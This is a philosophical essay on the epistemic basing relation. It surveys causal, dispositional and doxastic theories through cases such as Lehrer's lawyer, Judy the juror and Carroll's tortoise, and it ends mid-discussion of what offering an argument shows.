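Joseph Tolliver found a case in which Swain's account seems to get the direction of basing wrong. A physics student has learned that the length of a pendulum determines its period, the time it takes to complete a swing, and that she can calculate either from the other. For small swings, with *g* for the acceleration due to gravity, the period is

T = 2π√(L/g)

and so the length is

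L = gT²/4π²

She measures a pendulum, finds that it is one metre long, and calculates that its period is about two seconds. She bases her belief about the period on her belief about the length, not the other way round.

The measurement in fact caused her belief about the length. Suppose she had held both beliefs without making the measurement. Tolliver claims that her belief about the period would then have caused her belief about the length, since she knows how to calculate one from the other. If so, Swain's definition implies that she bases her belief about the length on her belief about the period. It also implies the reverse, because her belief about the length actually caused her belief about the period. Each belief would then be a basis for the other, although she measured only the length.

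The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply on Swain's behalf. The student would have to make a new inference to get from the period to the length. If we rule out extra inferences as too large a change in her situation, the period is no longer a pseudo-overdeterminant. The reply also seems to preserve Swain's verdict on the lawyer, who has already worked through the proof and needs no further inference.

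But suppose that the student checks her arithmetic by calculating back from two seconds to one metre. She has now made the inference, so the reply no longer works. The period still isn't why she believes that the pendulum is one metre long, since she worked out the period from the length. A defender of Swain would have to say why her check doesn't count when the lawyer's study of the proof does. The student's figure for the period depends on her measurement, whereas the lawyer's proof doesn't depend on the cards, but Swain's definition doesn't mention independence. Tolliver's solution abandons that definition and appeals instead to what the student believes about her evidence.

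### Dispositions to revise a belief

Swain considers what would happen if the actual causes of a belief were absent. Evans (2013), whose theory Schönherr discusses in detail, instead holds that a person bases a belief on a reason if and only if she is disposed to revise the belief when she loses the reason.

We revise beliefs by thinking. If a tumour sustains a patient's belief and surgery to remove the tumour also ends the belief, the patient has not revised it, so he had not based it on the tumour. Evans can therefore exclude some causes that sustain a belief without being reasons for it.

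Evans speaks of dispositions because a belief can be overdetermined. Suppose you have ten reasons for a belief, each sufficient on its own. If you lost one, you would rightly keep the belief rather than revise it. But a disposition can be present even when something prevents it from showing. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it would not break if we dropped it. Similarly, Evans can say that you are disposed to revise your belief when you lose any one of the ten reasons, but that the other nine *mask* the disposition.

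This fits Ruth, who relies on both the fingerprints and the eyewitness. But it may fit Omar too. If he lost the fingerprints and came to rely on the eyewitness, he would revise his belief if he then lost the eyewitness as well. Evans has to say whether Omar already has this disposition, masked by the fingerprints, or would acquire it only when he began to rely on the eyewitness. By a causal theorist's standards, his theory classifies Omar correctly only if Omar doesn't yet have the disposition.

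Evans's theory may not be an alternative to the causal theory. If someone would give up a belief on losing a reason, a natural explanation is that the reason was causally sustaining the belief. Evans acknowledges that some readers will find it hard to imagine this disposition without a causal sustainer. If they are right, his theory is a kind of causal theory, which he says is "fine with me".

### Judy and the moustache

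Schönherr thinks the disposition can exist even when the reason sustains nothing. He believes Lehrer's case has failed to persuade causal theorists because the lawyer is lucky and trusts something unreliable. He therefore looks for a belief that has neither defect but is still not caused by the good reasons for it.

Judy, a juror, believes that the defendant is guilty as soon as she sees him, because he has a strange-looking moustache. She then pays close attention to the evidence, which decisively proves his guilt. She becomes disposed to revise her belief if she loses some of this evidence, for example if she learns that the alleged murder weapon was a toy. She also becomes disposed to keep her belief if the moustache stops supporting it and she still has the evidence. If the defendant shaved, the evidence would sustain her belief instead. According to Schönherr, as long as he doesn't shave,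 the moustache sustains her belief and the evidence does nothing to sustain it.

Schönherr compares the evidence to a thermostat installed a week ago. The weather has been pleasant, so the thermostat has not yet turned on the heating or affected the room's temperature. But it would act if the temperature fell, so it controls the temperature. He argues that Judy's evidence controls her belief in the same sense, and that this control is what justification requires.

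His two dispositions distinguish Judy from the jurors and lawyers in the other cases:

| Believer | Actual cause of the belief | Gives up the belief on losing the good evidence? | Keeps the belief on losing its actual cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror who tosses a coin | The quarter | No | No |
| Lehrer's lawyer | The cards | No | No |
| Judy | The moustache | Yes | Yes |

One might object that if Judy understands the evidence and sees that it proves her belief, it will surely start to sustain the belief. Schönherr replies that this is an empirical question. He cites *predictive coding*, a theory on which the brain builds its picture of the world from its own predictions and uses signals from the senses to correct mistakes. On one reading of the theory, a signal that matches the prediction doesn't help produce what we see, although it still matters to whether we are justified. But the brain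 has to compare the signal with the prediction to detect a match. Arguably, a successful comparison helps keep the prediction in place, which would give the signal a causal role.

Schönherr then argues that Judy's belief would be no better if the evidence did sustain it. Bondy and Duncan Pritchard have suggested that basing a belief on evidence is valuable because it excludes a certain kind of luck. Their example is Helen, who believes there is ice cream in her freezer because she has an irrational fear that there isn't any. Her trustworthy roommate has also told her there is some. Helen is lucky to have good evidence for what she would have believed anyway.

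Schönherr compares two versions of Helen. In one, her roommate's word and her own fear together sustain her belief about the ice cream. In the other, the roommate's word is only disposed to sustain the belief. Both Helens would revise their belief if they lost the evidence, and both would have held it out of fear if the roommate had never spoken. They are equally lucky, so the causal connection makes no difference to luck.

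A causal theorist could respond that neither Helen is justified, because her fear is enough to produce the belief. Schönherr answers that every belief has causes other than reasons. That is true, but we can object to fear as a cause without objecting to background causes such as oxygen. A better answer is that it would be too strict to deny that a belief is justified whenever an emotion is enough to produce it. Suppose a mother would believe her son was innocent whatever happened at his trial, but she follows the trial carefully and finds conclusive evidence that he is. Her belief seems justified if she relies on the evidence, even though her love alone would have produced it.

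Schönherr also considers whether Judy deserves credit for her belief, using the example of Noemi, who manages a co-op that runs so well that she has not had to do anything. She would fix any problem that arose. Schönherr thinks we would praise her if we knew this, and that interfering needlessly would not make her a better manager. But we would probably praise Noemi for being a good manager and not for the co-op's success, which she has not affected. A causal theorist can similarly praise Judy's attitude to evidence and withhold judgement about her belief.

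Schönherr admits that Noemi would deserve no praise if she were in a coma from which someone would wake her in an emergency. He suggests that in that case she either lacks the disposition to intervene or fails to monitor the co-op. So a disposition alone may not be enough, and a full theory would need to say what monitoring is. He doesn't claim to give such a theory, since he is arguing only that a causal connection isn't necessary.

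If Judy's belief is justified and her evidence is not among its causes, the following two claims cannot both be true:

- A person bases a belief on a reason only if the reason is part of the belief's causal history.
- A reason justifies a person's belief only if she bases the belief on it.

Schönherr says that causal theorists must give up one of them. If they give up the first, they abandon the causal theory of basing and need another answer to the Argument from Explanation. If they give up the second, they can keep the theory, but it becomes less important, because a belief could be justified without being based on any reason.

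Another way out is to argue that the evidence does have a causal role. Judy would give up her belief if she learned that the weapon was a toy, even though the moustache would still look strange, so her belief depends counterfactually on her evidence. Many philosophers think that this kind of dependence is enough for causation, and McCain's test of changing one factor while holding the others fixed would classify her belief about the weapon as a cause. The thermostat is different, because the temperature would stay the same if we removed it on a warm day.

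Schönherr could reply that a belief can depend on evidence that doesn't sustain it. Suppose the city will demolish a bridge if an inspector withdraws its safety certificate. The bridge would not stand for long without the certificate, though it is the pillars that hold it up. Perhaps Judy's evidence is like the certificate and the moustache is like the pillars. This reply is coherent, but it persuades only people who think that a sustaining cause must do what the pillars do. Anyone who counts the certificate as a cause of the bridge's still standing can say that Judy does base her belief on her evidence.

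Schönherr can't avoid this reply by making Judy's belief independent of her evidence. If the moustache would keep her believing even after she learned that the weapon was a toy, her evidence would not control her belief, and she would resemble the juror with the quarter. His argument is therefore strongest against causal theorists who think a reason must sustain a belief as a rope holds up a plant. Against those who explain causation by dependence or intervention, it may show only that a reason can become a cause of a belief without any noticeable change.

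### Does justification require basing?

Some philosophers would accept the second horn of Schönherr's dilemma. In *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?*, Silva (2015) denies that a justified belief must be based on a good reason. He takes a justified belief to be a permissible one and compares it to a permissible action, since the man who rescued a child for a bad reason still acted permissibly.

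Silva notes that in many ethical theories, an action can be permissible even if its motive is bad. Consequentialists judge an action by its results. W. D. Ross's list of basic duties includes keeping promises and repairing harm, but no duty to act for good reasons. Even in virtue ethics, where the right action is what a virtuous person would do, someone who isn't virtuous can do the same thing for other reasons.

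Silva agrees that something is wrong when a person has good evidence but believes for a bad reason. One of his examples is Henry, who understands compelling arguments for evolution but stubbornly rejects it until a tarot reader tells him it is true. Most epistemologists say that Henry's belief is unjustified. Silva offers two other explanations. Henry may deserve blame, or at least no praise, for ignoring the arguments. He also doesn't *know* that evolution occurred, because the tarot reader was right by accident. If these explain what is wrong, we don't also have to say that his belief is unjustified.

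Silva concedes that people aren't always blameworthy for basing a belief on a bad reason. An evil demon might secretly make someone do this even though she has tried as hard as she can to reason well. Silva says that she still deserves no praise for the belief. He compares her to an archer in a competition who thinks he is supposed to shoot passing animals, aims at a bird, and hits the bullseye. We might admire the archer's effort, but we would not commend him for the shot.

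Whether Silva is right matters because philosophers use the basing requirement to attack theories of justification. John Pollock and Joseph Cruz used it against *coherentism*, the view that only a belief's fit with the person's other beliefs justifies it. People hardly ever base beliefs on facts about coherence, so if justification requires basing, coherentism implies that hardly any beliefs are justified. Gibbs's argument about Bayesian credences has much the same structure. Both arguments fail if a belief can be justified without being based on what justifies it. But Silva accepts that knowledge requires basing, so coherentists would still have to explain how anyone knows anything.

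Oliveira (2015), in *Non-Agential Permissibility in Epistemology*, rejects the parallel because we do not choose our beliefs. He supports this reply by distinguishing two uses of "ought". To say that someone ought to save a child is to state a requirement, which he can choose to obey or not, while to say that the world ought to be just is to describe an ideal, which requires nothing of anyone in particular. Oliveira thinks that claims about what people ought to believe also describe an ideal. A rescuer with a bad motive may have done all that morality requires, but a belief held for a bad reason falls short of the ideal.

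He adds that praise and blame make sense only when someone could have chosen differently. For example, a clock ought to strike on the hour, but we don't blame it for being fast. If we have no choice about our beliefs, Silva can't explain Henry's defect by saying that Henry deserves blame.

This is a fair reply to Silva's first explanation, for those who accept that we lack the relevant choice. It does not affect his second, since Henry can lack knowledge whether or not anyone can blame him. It is also not obvious that a justified belief has to meet the ideal. We count a clock as working properly when it is a few seconds slow, and we might similarly count a belief as justified even if a better basis would improve it. In *Response to Oliveira on Doxastic Justification*, Silva also objects that he used ethics only as an analogy, not as a premise.

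If the comparison is only an analogy, however, it gives us less reason to accept that the coin-tossing juror is justified. Philosophers use the technical term "doxastic justification" largely to distinguish a juror who uses her evidence from one who merely has it. On Silva's view, both jurors are justified as long as they believe what their evidence supports, so the term no longer distinguishes them. We would then need another word for what the coin-tosser lacks, and "knowledge" would not work, because a juror who uses excellent but misleading evidence also lacks knowledge.

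Schönherr sets Silva's proposal aside as more radical than most philosophers would accept. He still requires a connection between a justified belief and the reasons for it, but he thinks control is enough. This weaker requirement excludes the coin-tossing juror, whose evidence would not have stopped her from acquitting the defendant if the quarter had landed tails. So someone who thinks Judy's belief is justified can accept Schönherr's conclusion without defending the juror.

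## Judging that a reason is a good one

Lehrer's lawyer believes his client is innocent because of the cards, but he also judges that the proof is a good reason to believe it. On *doxastic* theories of basing, someone who holds a belief and thinks a certain reason is a good one for holding it bases the belief on that reason, whatever caused the belief. On these theories, the lawyer's belief is therefore based on the proof.

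### Tolliver and Leite

Tolliver, who devised the pendulum case against Swain, wanted a theory that would handle it and still agree with Lehrer about the lawyer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a person bases her belief that *b* on a reason *r* at a given time if and only if:

1. she believes both *b* and *r* at that time;
2. she believes that the truth of *r* is evidence for the truth of *b*;
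3. if she had come to believe *r* for the first time just then, she would have become more confident that *b* is at least as likely as she now takes it to be.

The third condition is meant to settle the direction of basing. The physics student thinks that the pendulum's length is evidence for its period and that the period is evidence for its length, so the second condition holds both ways. Suppose she is 95% sure that the period is two seconds. If she were only now learning the length, she would become more confident that a period of two seconds is at least 95% likely. According to Tolliver, the period can't make her any surer of the length, because she needs the length to calculate the period.

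That is true as long as she would still have to calculate the period. If she had instead learned the period by timing a few swings, knowing it would have made her surer of the length. So Tolliver has to say which changes in her situation we may imagine, much as Swain did.

The encyclopedia and Ye both cite Adam Leite as thinking that a judgement of this kind is enough for basing. In Leite's 2004 work on justification, people make considerations their reasons by undertaking commitments when they deliberate and defend their beliefs. In *Believing One's Reasons Are Good* (2008), he adds that someone can make a consideration her current reason by sincerely appealing to it in defence of a belief, even if she did not reach the belief that way. But he mainly argues there that the judgement is *necessary*. In his example, a man says that his lawn has moles because it is full of holes, hillocks and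 collapsed tunnels. Asked whether these are good reasons for thinking that a lawn has moles, he replies that he hasn't the faintest idea. Leite can hardly imagine a competent adult saying this seriously. If the man really has no view on whether they are good reasons, it is hard to see how the holes could be *his* reason.

The encyclopedia's example of Ezekiel shows why judging that a reason is a good one isn't sufficient for basing a belief on that reason. Ezekiel belongs to a religious cult and believes whatever its leader, Exidor, tells him, including that his faith in God is a good reason for all his other beliefs. He also believes that it is raining, because he can see the rain. A doxastic theory implies that he bases this belief on his belief in God. Tolliver's third condition doesn't obviously prevent this, since anyone who trusted Exidor as Ezekiel does would become more confident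 that it was raining if they came to believe in God. Toshiro's case raises a similar problem, because he too thinks that his reason, the news report, justifies his belief, although the belief came from subliminal messages.

Leite has more ways to respond to Ezekiel's case than Tolliver does. He sets aside "cases of irrationality", and Ezekiel's may be one. He also says that when someone responsibly holds a belief on the basis of a reason, her view that the reason supports the belief must play the right part in a psychological explanation of why she holds it. Ezekiel's view about God plays no such part in explaining his belief about the rain. But once Leite appeals to what explains the belief, he has to tell the causal theorist what kind of explanation this is.

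Some people also seem to have reasons without judging them to be good. A small child sees that the dog's lead is missing from its hook and concludes that the dog is out, though she may have no concept of evidence. An adult may be unaware of her reason, like the customer who responds to subliminal messages about pretzels, and so can't judge it to be good. A doxastic theorist can replace the belief that the reason is good with a simpler awareness of support, like Moser's, which helps with the child but not with the unconscious reason.

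### Korcz's either-or theory

In 2000, Korcz proposed that either a cause or a judgement can establish basing. In a simplified form, his theory is that someone bases a belief on a reason she still has if and only if at least one of these is true:

- the reason is an *internal* cause or sustainer of the belief, and she has not rejected it;
- she believes or is aware that it is a good reason for the belief, the reason and the belief are both internal causes of her thinking so, and she has no contrary view.

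A cause is internal if every link in the chain is a belief, an inference, or another reason such as an experience. Plantinga's belief that he sees Sylvia makes him drop a cup, which leads to his belief about his leg, so the first belief is not an internal cause of the second. The lawyer meets the second condition, because he has worked through the proof and judges it good as a result. Ezekiel doesn't, because his opinion of his belief in God comes from Exidor rather than from considering that belief and the rain together.

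Korcz admits that it is hard to say exactly which events are internal. Ye objects that ordinary inference may also involve purely physical brain events, which are not beliefs, reasons or inferences. If we ignore such events, Wilt's belief about his lettuce seems to be an internal cause of his belief about the Patriots, and he has never rejected it.

The clause about rejection is meant for people who change their reasons while keeping a belief. For example, someone believes that Pablo Neruda was a revolutionary and that all great poets are revolutionaries, and concludes that he was a great poet. She later sees that this doesn't follow, but by then she has come to believe that every winner of the Nobel Prize in literature is a great poet, and that Neruda won it. She still believes her original premises, but she no longer bases her conclusion on them. That seems right if the old premises no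 longer help sustain her belief. But a juror might sincerely decide that the defendant's face is no evidence against him while his face continues to sustain her belief that he is guilty. On Korcz's theory, she no longer bases the belief on his face, simply because she has rejected it as a reason.

Critics can also call the theory *ad hoc*. Basing is presumably one relation, and a definition with two such different halves looks like two theories joined together to get the right answer about the lawyer. The reply in the encyclopedia is that both halves describe ways of taking account of a reason. A reason can simply move us to believe something, or we can evaluate it. Doxastic theorists require this evaluation, while causal theorists make it unnecessary, although the ability to reflect on beliefs is often thought to distinguish human beings from other animals.

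This reply explains what the two halves have in common, but it is less clear that the lawyer has taken account of the proof *in believing* that his client is innocent, rather than in forming an opinion about the proof. Audi thought the lawyer was merely rationalising. Korcz answers that he needn't be, since he has no doubts about the proof and is not dissatisfied with his original reason, the cards. The lawyer may well be sincere, then, but so is Toshiro, and the causal theorist did not accuse the lawyer of lying.

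### Ye's second-order cause

According to Ye, someone bases her belief that *p* on a reason *R* if and only if *R* causes the belief and does so because she believes that *R* supports *p*.

Ye compares this to using a computer. Pressing the mouse button makes the cursor move because engineers built the machine to work that way. Following Fred Dretske, Ye calls the press the *triggering* cause and the engineers' work the *structuring* cause. When someone infers that she is mortal from the premise that all humans are, the premise triggers the conclusion. Her view that the premise supports the conclusion is the structuring cause, so Ye doesn't count that view as another premise.

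Ye uses the example of Joe to argue that we can't identify deviant chains by examining their links. Whenever Joe believes he is late for class, he runs, and whenever he runs, he believes he is running. So his belief that he is late reliably and habitually causes his belief that he is running. This looks like the manifestation of a disposition to form beliefs, which is what Turri requires, but Joe's lateness isn't his reason for believing that he is running. Ye's explanation is that the chain doesn't depend on Joe thinking that lateness is a sign of running. The same explanation applies to Plantinga's case, since Plantinga doesn't think that seeing Sylvia supports any conclusion about his leg.

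The three theories differ as follows, if we assume that Ezekiel's belief in God has no effect on his belief about the rain:

| Theory | Does Plantinga base his belief about his leg on seeing Sylvia? | Does the lawyer base his belief on the proof? | Does Ezekiel base his belief about the rain on his belief in God? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolliver | No | Yes | Yes |
| Korcz | No | Yes | No |
| Ye | No | No | No |

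Ye's answer about the lawyer follows from the requirement that the reason cause the belief. The cards convince the lawyer because he thinks they show who is guilty, so he does base his belief on them.

Ye argues that it is not enough for the reason and the judgement to cause the belief together. Suppose someone thinks that the room is hot and that this supports the conclusion that she is perspiring. The two thoughts together excite her, so she perspires, notices it, and believes that she is perspiring. The heat of the room is not her reason for believing this. Ye concludes that the judgement must explain why the reason causes the belief.

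But we can change the example so that it does. Suppose she is about to give a speech and dreads sweating in front of an audience. The thought that the room is hot alarms her only because she thinks that heat is a sign that she is perspiring. Her judgement now makes the thought about the room lead to her belief, but it does so through her alarm and the sweat it causes. She seems to meet Ye's condition, yet she bases her belief on feeling herself sweat. Ye would have to add that the judgement must work in the right way, so the problem of deviant chains arises again for the judgement.

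Another advantage of the theory is that it suggests what makes basing *proper*, a question raised by the example of Turri's jurors. According to Ye, someone properly bases a belief on a reason when her belief that the reason supports it is justified. Miss Improper's belief about support isn't justified, because she got it from tea leaves. Mr Lacy's isn't either, since he thinks that any two premises support anything.

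Ye applies this to a detective who has correctly concluded from fingerprints and testimony that Jack is the murderer. The detective then gets evidence that someone had put a drug that undetectably damages people's reasoning in his coffee. The fingerprints still point to Jack, and the coffee has no bearing on his guilt, but it seems the detective should become less confident. Ye's explanation is that the detective still has propositional justification but can no longer justifiably believe that his evidence supports the conclusion, so he can't properly base the conclusion on it.

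### The tortoise's notebook

Ye's requirement is close to Paul Boghossian's *taking condition* on inference. To infer a conclusion, a thinker must take her premises to support it, and must draw it because she takes them to support it. The condition is meant to distinguish inference, which a person does, from one belief merely causing another. The condition invites a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895 in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles".

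We can retell the story with Mr Ponens's premises. The tortoise accepts these two claims, but hasn't concluded that the Spurs will win:

1. If the Spurs play the Pistons, the Spurs will win.
2. The Spurs will play the Pistons.

Achilles says that he must accept the conclusion if he accepts the premises. The tortoise obligingly writes this down as something else he accepts:

3. If (1) and (2) are true, the Spurs will win.

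He now has three premises and still no conclusion. Achilles points out that the three together guarantee that the Spurs will win, and the tortoise adds that too:

4. If (1), (2) and (3) are true, the Spurs will win.

If taking one's premises to support a conclusion means adding a premise stating that they support it, nobody can ever complete an inference. Each added premise creates a larger set, and the reasoner then needs another premise to link that set to the conclusion.

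Leite replies that Achilles' mistake was to let the tortoise write the principle down *as a premise*. A chemist infers that a solution is acidic because the litmus paper turned red. To infer this, she must think that red litmus paper is evidence of acid. She relies on that thought when she treats the colour as relevant, but it isn't part of her evidence about the solution. We can sensibly ask her whether red litmus really indicates acid. If she says it does, it would be odd to ask whether the redness, together with the fact that redness indicates acid, indicates acid.

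Leite concedes that the usual causal tests don't reveal this difference. The chemist would give up her conclusion if she stopped believing either that the paper was red or that redness indicates acid, although only one of these beliefs is a premise. He thinks the difference is clear enough in particular cases that he doesn't need an account of what it consists in.

Titus and Carter object that the background belief must do something to distinguish inference from brute causation. If it only causes the thinker to move from premise to conclusion, the process is still brute causation. If she must also regard the belief as bearing on the inference, we can ask what regarding it that way involves, and appealing to another belief would restart the regress.

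Boghossian also argues that the background belief can't help. Suppose someone knows that an argument by modus ponens is valid. To use this knowledge, she would have to reason that anyone who is justified in believing the premises of a valid argument is justified in drawing its conclusion, that she is justified in believing these premises, and so that she is justified in drawing this conclusion. That is itself an inference by modus ponens. Leite answers that she is thinking about the Spurs. She considers what the premises show and concludes that the Spurs will win, without having to reach any conclusion about whether she is justified.

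Boghossian's own solution is to treat following a rule as something we can't analyse further. A thinker who follows a rule of inference thereby takes her premises to support her conclusion, without needing an extra belief that they do. This stops the regress, but as Titus and Carter complain, it explains little about what distinguishes inference from other mental processes, which is what we wanted to know.

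*The Hereby-Commit Account of Inference* (2022) says the error is to assume that the taking must come before the inference and cause it. On this account, to draw the conclusion is already to represent the premises as supporting it, so the tortoise has nothing further to write down. But if the taking and the drawing are the same act, we can no longer explain why someone drew a conclusion by saying that she took her premises to support it. Ye could not accept this solution, because Ye needs the taking to be a cause.

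Others give up the condition. Boghossian holds that a process below the level of the person can't satisfy it. Wright (2012) agrees, on the assumption that inference must meet the condition, and concludes that we should drop it. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* allows that we may have to treat our premises as supporting our conclusions, but only in the trivial sense that we infer the conclusions from them. Pavese draws a related lesson from Carroll, that reasoning must take something for granted. *Reasoning without regress* (2019) criticizes the existing repairs, both those that treat taking as a belief and those that treat it as some other attitude.

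Carroll's story refutes the view that a thinker needs a premise for every step, but it doesn't show that the chemist has no opinion about litmus paper, or that the opinion plays no causal role. Anyone who drops the taking condition still has to distinguish Mr Ponens from Wilt in some other way, perhaps by the cognitive traits Turri describes.

Ye faces a different regress. If proper basing requires a *justified* belief about support, and that belief must be properly based on something else, we need a further justified belief, and so on. Ye answers that the series ends with basic beliefs, such as the belief that modus ponens is a correct rule, which are justified without being based on any reason. Ye accepts that, as a result, evidence about our own unreliability can't undermine these beliefs in the way it undermines the detective's.

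### Neta's account

Neta holds that a thinker's own treatment of a reason makes it explain her belief. He came to this view through a puzzle about how people lose justification. So-Hyun believes that a dog is a Chinese Crested because it looks the way she remembers the breed. Her belief would become less justified if she learned that the dog is some other breed, or that her memory for breeds is poor. It would also become less justified if an eminent statistician who can read minds assured her that her total evidence, whatever she thinks, doesn't support it. Yet she would have no new reason to doubt any of that evidence, and no independent reason to think the dog is another breed. Neta calls this last case *side defeat*, because it attacks the connection between the reason and the belief, and he thinks a theory of basing should explain it.

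Neta objects to the obvious explanation, which is that So-Hyun believes her evidence supports her conclusion and the statistician has undermined that belief. In Neta's deliberately bizarre counterexample, So-Hyun has strong evidence that people who correctly see how a reason supports a belief usually have a disorder that stops the belief from responding to the reason. She could remain sure that her memory supports her belief, yet have good grounds to doubt that she holds it because of her memory. Her belief would then suffer side defeat, although nothing had undermined her view that her memory supports it.

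Neta also rejects the view that basing is just a disposition to move from the reason to the belief. We can have justified but false beliefs about our dispositions. If So-Hyun justifiably but wrongly thought that some other reason had led her to the belief, then learning that her memory didn't support it would, from her perspective, give her no reason to give it up.

Neta concludes that the thinker must represent the connection that explains her belief, and represent it as justifying. He adds that this representation must help constitute the connection, and uses Davidson's climber to show why. Suppose the desire that unnerves the climber also makes him think of the connection between that desire and his loosened grip as a justifying one. He still hasn't let go for that reason. Neta compares basing to pronouncing a couple married, because the pronouncement helps make them married.

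Neta (2019), in *The Basing Relation*, combines this idea with dispositions. When a thinker bases a belief on a reason, she exercises a disposition to respond to the reason with the belief. Her representing it, as her own, as justifying makes it that particular exercise. The representation is about this very response, somewhat as "this promise" is about the promise the speaker is making.

The disposition explains why Toshiro, whose aphasia blocks any response to the news report, doesn't base his belief on it. But the representation plays no part in that explanation, so the account looks more like a causal theory with an added condition. Titus and Carter object that the condition may not add enough, because a person might have a merely mechanical disposition to form a belief whenever she has both the reason and the representation. Neta can reply that the representation is part of the response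 rather than another input to it. We would still want to know what being part of the response requires, beyond occurring at the same time as the response.

### How much reflection basing requires

People who object that all these accounts demand too much usually start with children. Leite agrees that very young children and most animals can't meet his requirement, but he doesn't see this as a problem. He is describing what it takes to believe *responsibly*, and we don't hold a two-year-old responsible for her beliefs. To show what responsibility adds, he imagines that as you leave the table at a restaurant, you tell him to eat your chocolate terrine. He doesn't hear you over the noise, but eats it anyway. He had permission, but we can still criticise him because he didn't know he had it.

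This is a good answer about responsibility, but not about basing. The child who notices the missing lead may not be answerable for her belief that the dog is out, but the lead's absence still seems to be her reason for it.

Ye tries to make the requirement easier to meet by saying that someone can think "if this, then that" without the phrase "evidential support", and that the belief needn't be conscious or in words. If a two-year-old lacks even such a belief, Ye doubts that the child bases his beliefs on his experience at all. If seeing a tree simply causes the child to believe that there is a tree, Ye finds no difference between him and Joe, whose lateness causes him to believe that he is running. Neta makes a similar point about concepts, saying that any child old enough to ask why the chicken crossed the road understands questions about the reasons for which someone does something. Neta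 doesn't know whether infants understand them.

The comparison between the child and Joe is hard to accept. Joe's belief that he is late causes his belief that he is running only by making him run, and he would still believe he was running if he were doing it for fun. The child's belief depends directly on what he sees. If he walks around what he takes to be a tree and finds a painted board, he may well stop believing that it is a tree, which looks like a response to evidence even if he has no opinion about what experience supports.

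The same difficulty arises with adults who can't say what their reasons are, or who disown them. Neta's example is someone who is angry with a neighbour and thinks that his reasons, whatever they are, are almost certainly bad. Neta says that some part of him must still be treating them as justifying his anger. This preserves the account, but our only evidence that this part exists is that he is angry for those reasons.

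The same thing tends to happen whenever someone weakens the requirement so that children and unreflective adults can meet it. We can check whether someone has a full belief about support, and many people who have reasons seem to lack one. If taking a reason to support a belief is just being disposed to form the belief in response to the reason, children can do it, but so can Wilt if his malfunction is regular enough. Moser's wordless awareness falls somewhere between the two, and its defenders would have to show that a child could lack it and still learn from the missing lead that the dog was out.

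## How the origin of an argument affects its weight for others

Suppose the juror who tossed a quarter has to persuade a colleague who missed part of the trial. She knows the evidence and explains it to him: the fingerprints, the eyewitnesses, the motive and the threat. She believes the defendant is guilty because of the coin toss, not this evidence, so on most views her belief lacks doxastic justification. But her colleague can study the photographs and the transcript and form a well-founded belief in the defendant's guilt from them. If she tells him only that she has thought hard about the case and is sure, he has to rely on her judgment, which she based on the toss.

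Someone who hears an argument can ask whether its premises support its conclusion, and also what she can infer from the fact that the speaker offered it. How the speaker reached the conclusion does not affect whether the premises support it, but it can greatly affect what the listener can infer from the speaker's offering the argument.

### Proofs and trust

A valid proof is valid even if its author dreamed the theorem or wrote the proof to win a bet. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, calls a proof *transferable* if a relevant expert will become convinced of the conclusion just by considering the steps, without knowing how the author found them. *Deductive proofs* (2012), a blog post on Easwaran's idea, traces this feature to the origins of deduction in debates between opponents, who could not trust each other's claims.

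Easwaran contrasts such proofs with the Miller-Rabin test, a quick way to check whether a large number *n* is prime. A mathematician picks smaller numbers at random and does a short calculation with each. If *n* is prime, it always passes, but if it is not, it fails for at least three quarters of the possible picks. So the probability that a non-prime passes with all of *k* random picks is at most 1/4ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for ten picks.

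The mathematician who ran the test can be almost certain that *n* is prime. Her readers can check every calculation, but they are in a worse position, because one can often find a hundred numbers that fail to expose a non-prime. Her list shows them very little unless they trust that she picked the numbers at random. A fixed public list, such as successive digits of π, would not always help, since she might have searched for a non-prime *n* that the list fails to expose. Readers can rerun the test with their own random numbers, but then they are relying on new evidence instead of hers.

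Easwaran uses this difference to explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs but accept long proofs with gaps. Don Fallis, whose earlier work Easwaran was answering, replies in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that transferability does not explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs *completely*. Fallis may be right, since scientists publish experiments that readers have to take partly on trust, and Easwaran himself leaves open whether mathematicians should be stricter. But the two kinds of proof still differ, because some of the support from the Miller-Rabin test comes from a fact about the author that is not on the page.

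People who can't follow an argument depend on such facts even more. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons, and the listener sensibly finds the geologist's claim much more probable. Goldman (2001) lists in *Experts* five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when experts disagree: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, what qualified people think of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. Only the arguments are about the subject in dispute, and a novice may be able to judge only who seems to be winning.

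### "The Bottom Line"

*The Bottom Line* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Certain signs, such as a blue stamp, make it more likely that a box contains the diamond. The owner of box B outbids the owner of box A for the services of a clever arguer. The arguer begins by writing in permanent ink, at the bottom of a sheet of paper, that box B contains the diamond. Above this he lists only the signs that favour B. A curious inquirer works in the opposite order, first listing all the signs on both boxes and then calculating from them an 85% chance that the diamond is in B.

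If the signs had been different, the inquirer would have written a different number. The arguer's conclusion depends only on who paid more, so no argument he writes above it can make it a better guide to where the diamond is. Yudkowsky applies this to a driver who hears his brakes squeal and looks for reasons his car might not need repairs. The driver's safety depends on the rule that produced his conclusion, which is never to repair anything expensive, and not on the reasons he finds afterwards.

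An example with invented numbers shows the limits of this argument. Suppose that box B's owner hires the arguer in 1,000 auctions, that B contains the diamond in 500 of them, and that 80% of boxes with diamonds have a blue stamp, as do 40% of empty boxes. The arguer concludes every time that the diamond is in B, and he is right half the time. But B has a blue stamp in 600 auctions, and in 400 of those it contains the diamond. So a buyer who looks at B and sees the stamp should raise her probability from 50% to about 67%. She learns nothing from the arguer's conclusion, but the stamp is as good a sign as if the inquirer had pointed it out.

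Yudkowsky shows that reasons found after a conclusion is fixed cannot make the process that chose it more reliable. This does not mean that the reasons are bad, that the conclusion is false, or that someone else should ignore the reasons.

The argument also assumes that the conclusion can't be revised once it is written down. Darwin thought of natural selection before he had strong evidence for it, then spent years collecting the evidence. This would be a fault only if he would have kept the theory whatever he found. A contributor to the discussion in *Against the Bottom Line* says that what matters is the quality of the process that selected the conclusion, and that this process can include a search for arguments if a failed search would change the result.

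The quarter determined the juror's original conclusion, but the same is true of her if she later reviews the testimony and would have changed her mind had it pointed the other way.

### What it shows that someone offered an argument

We can measure what the offer of an argument shows by a *likelihood ratio*:

P(she offers this argument, given that the claim is true) / P(she offers this argument, given that the claim is false)

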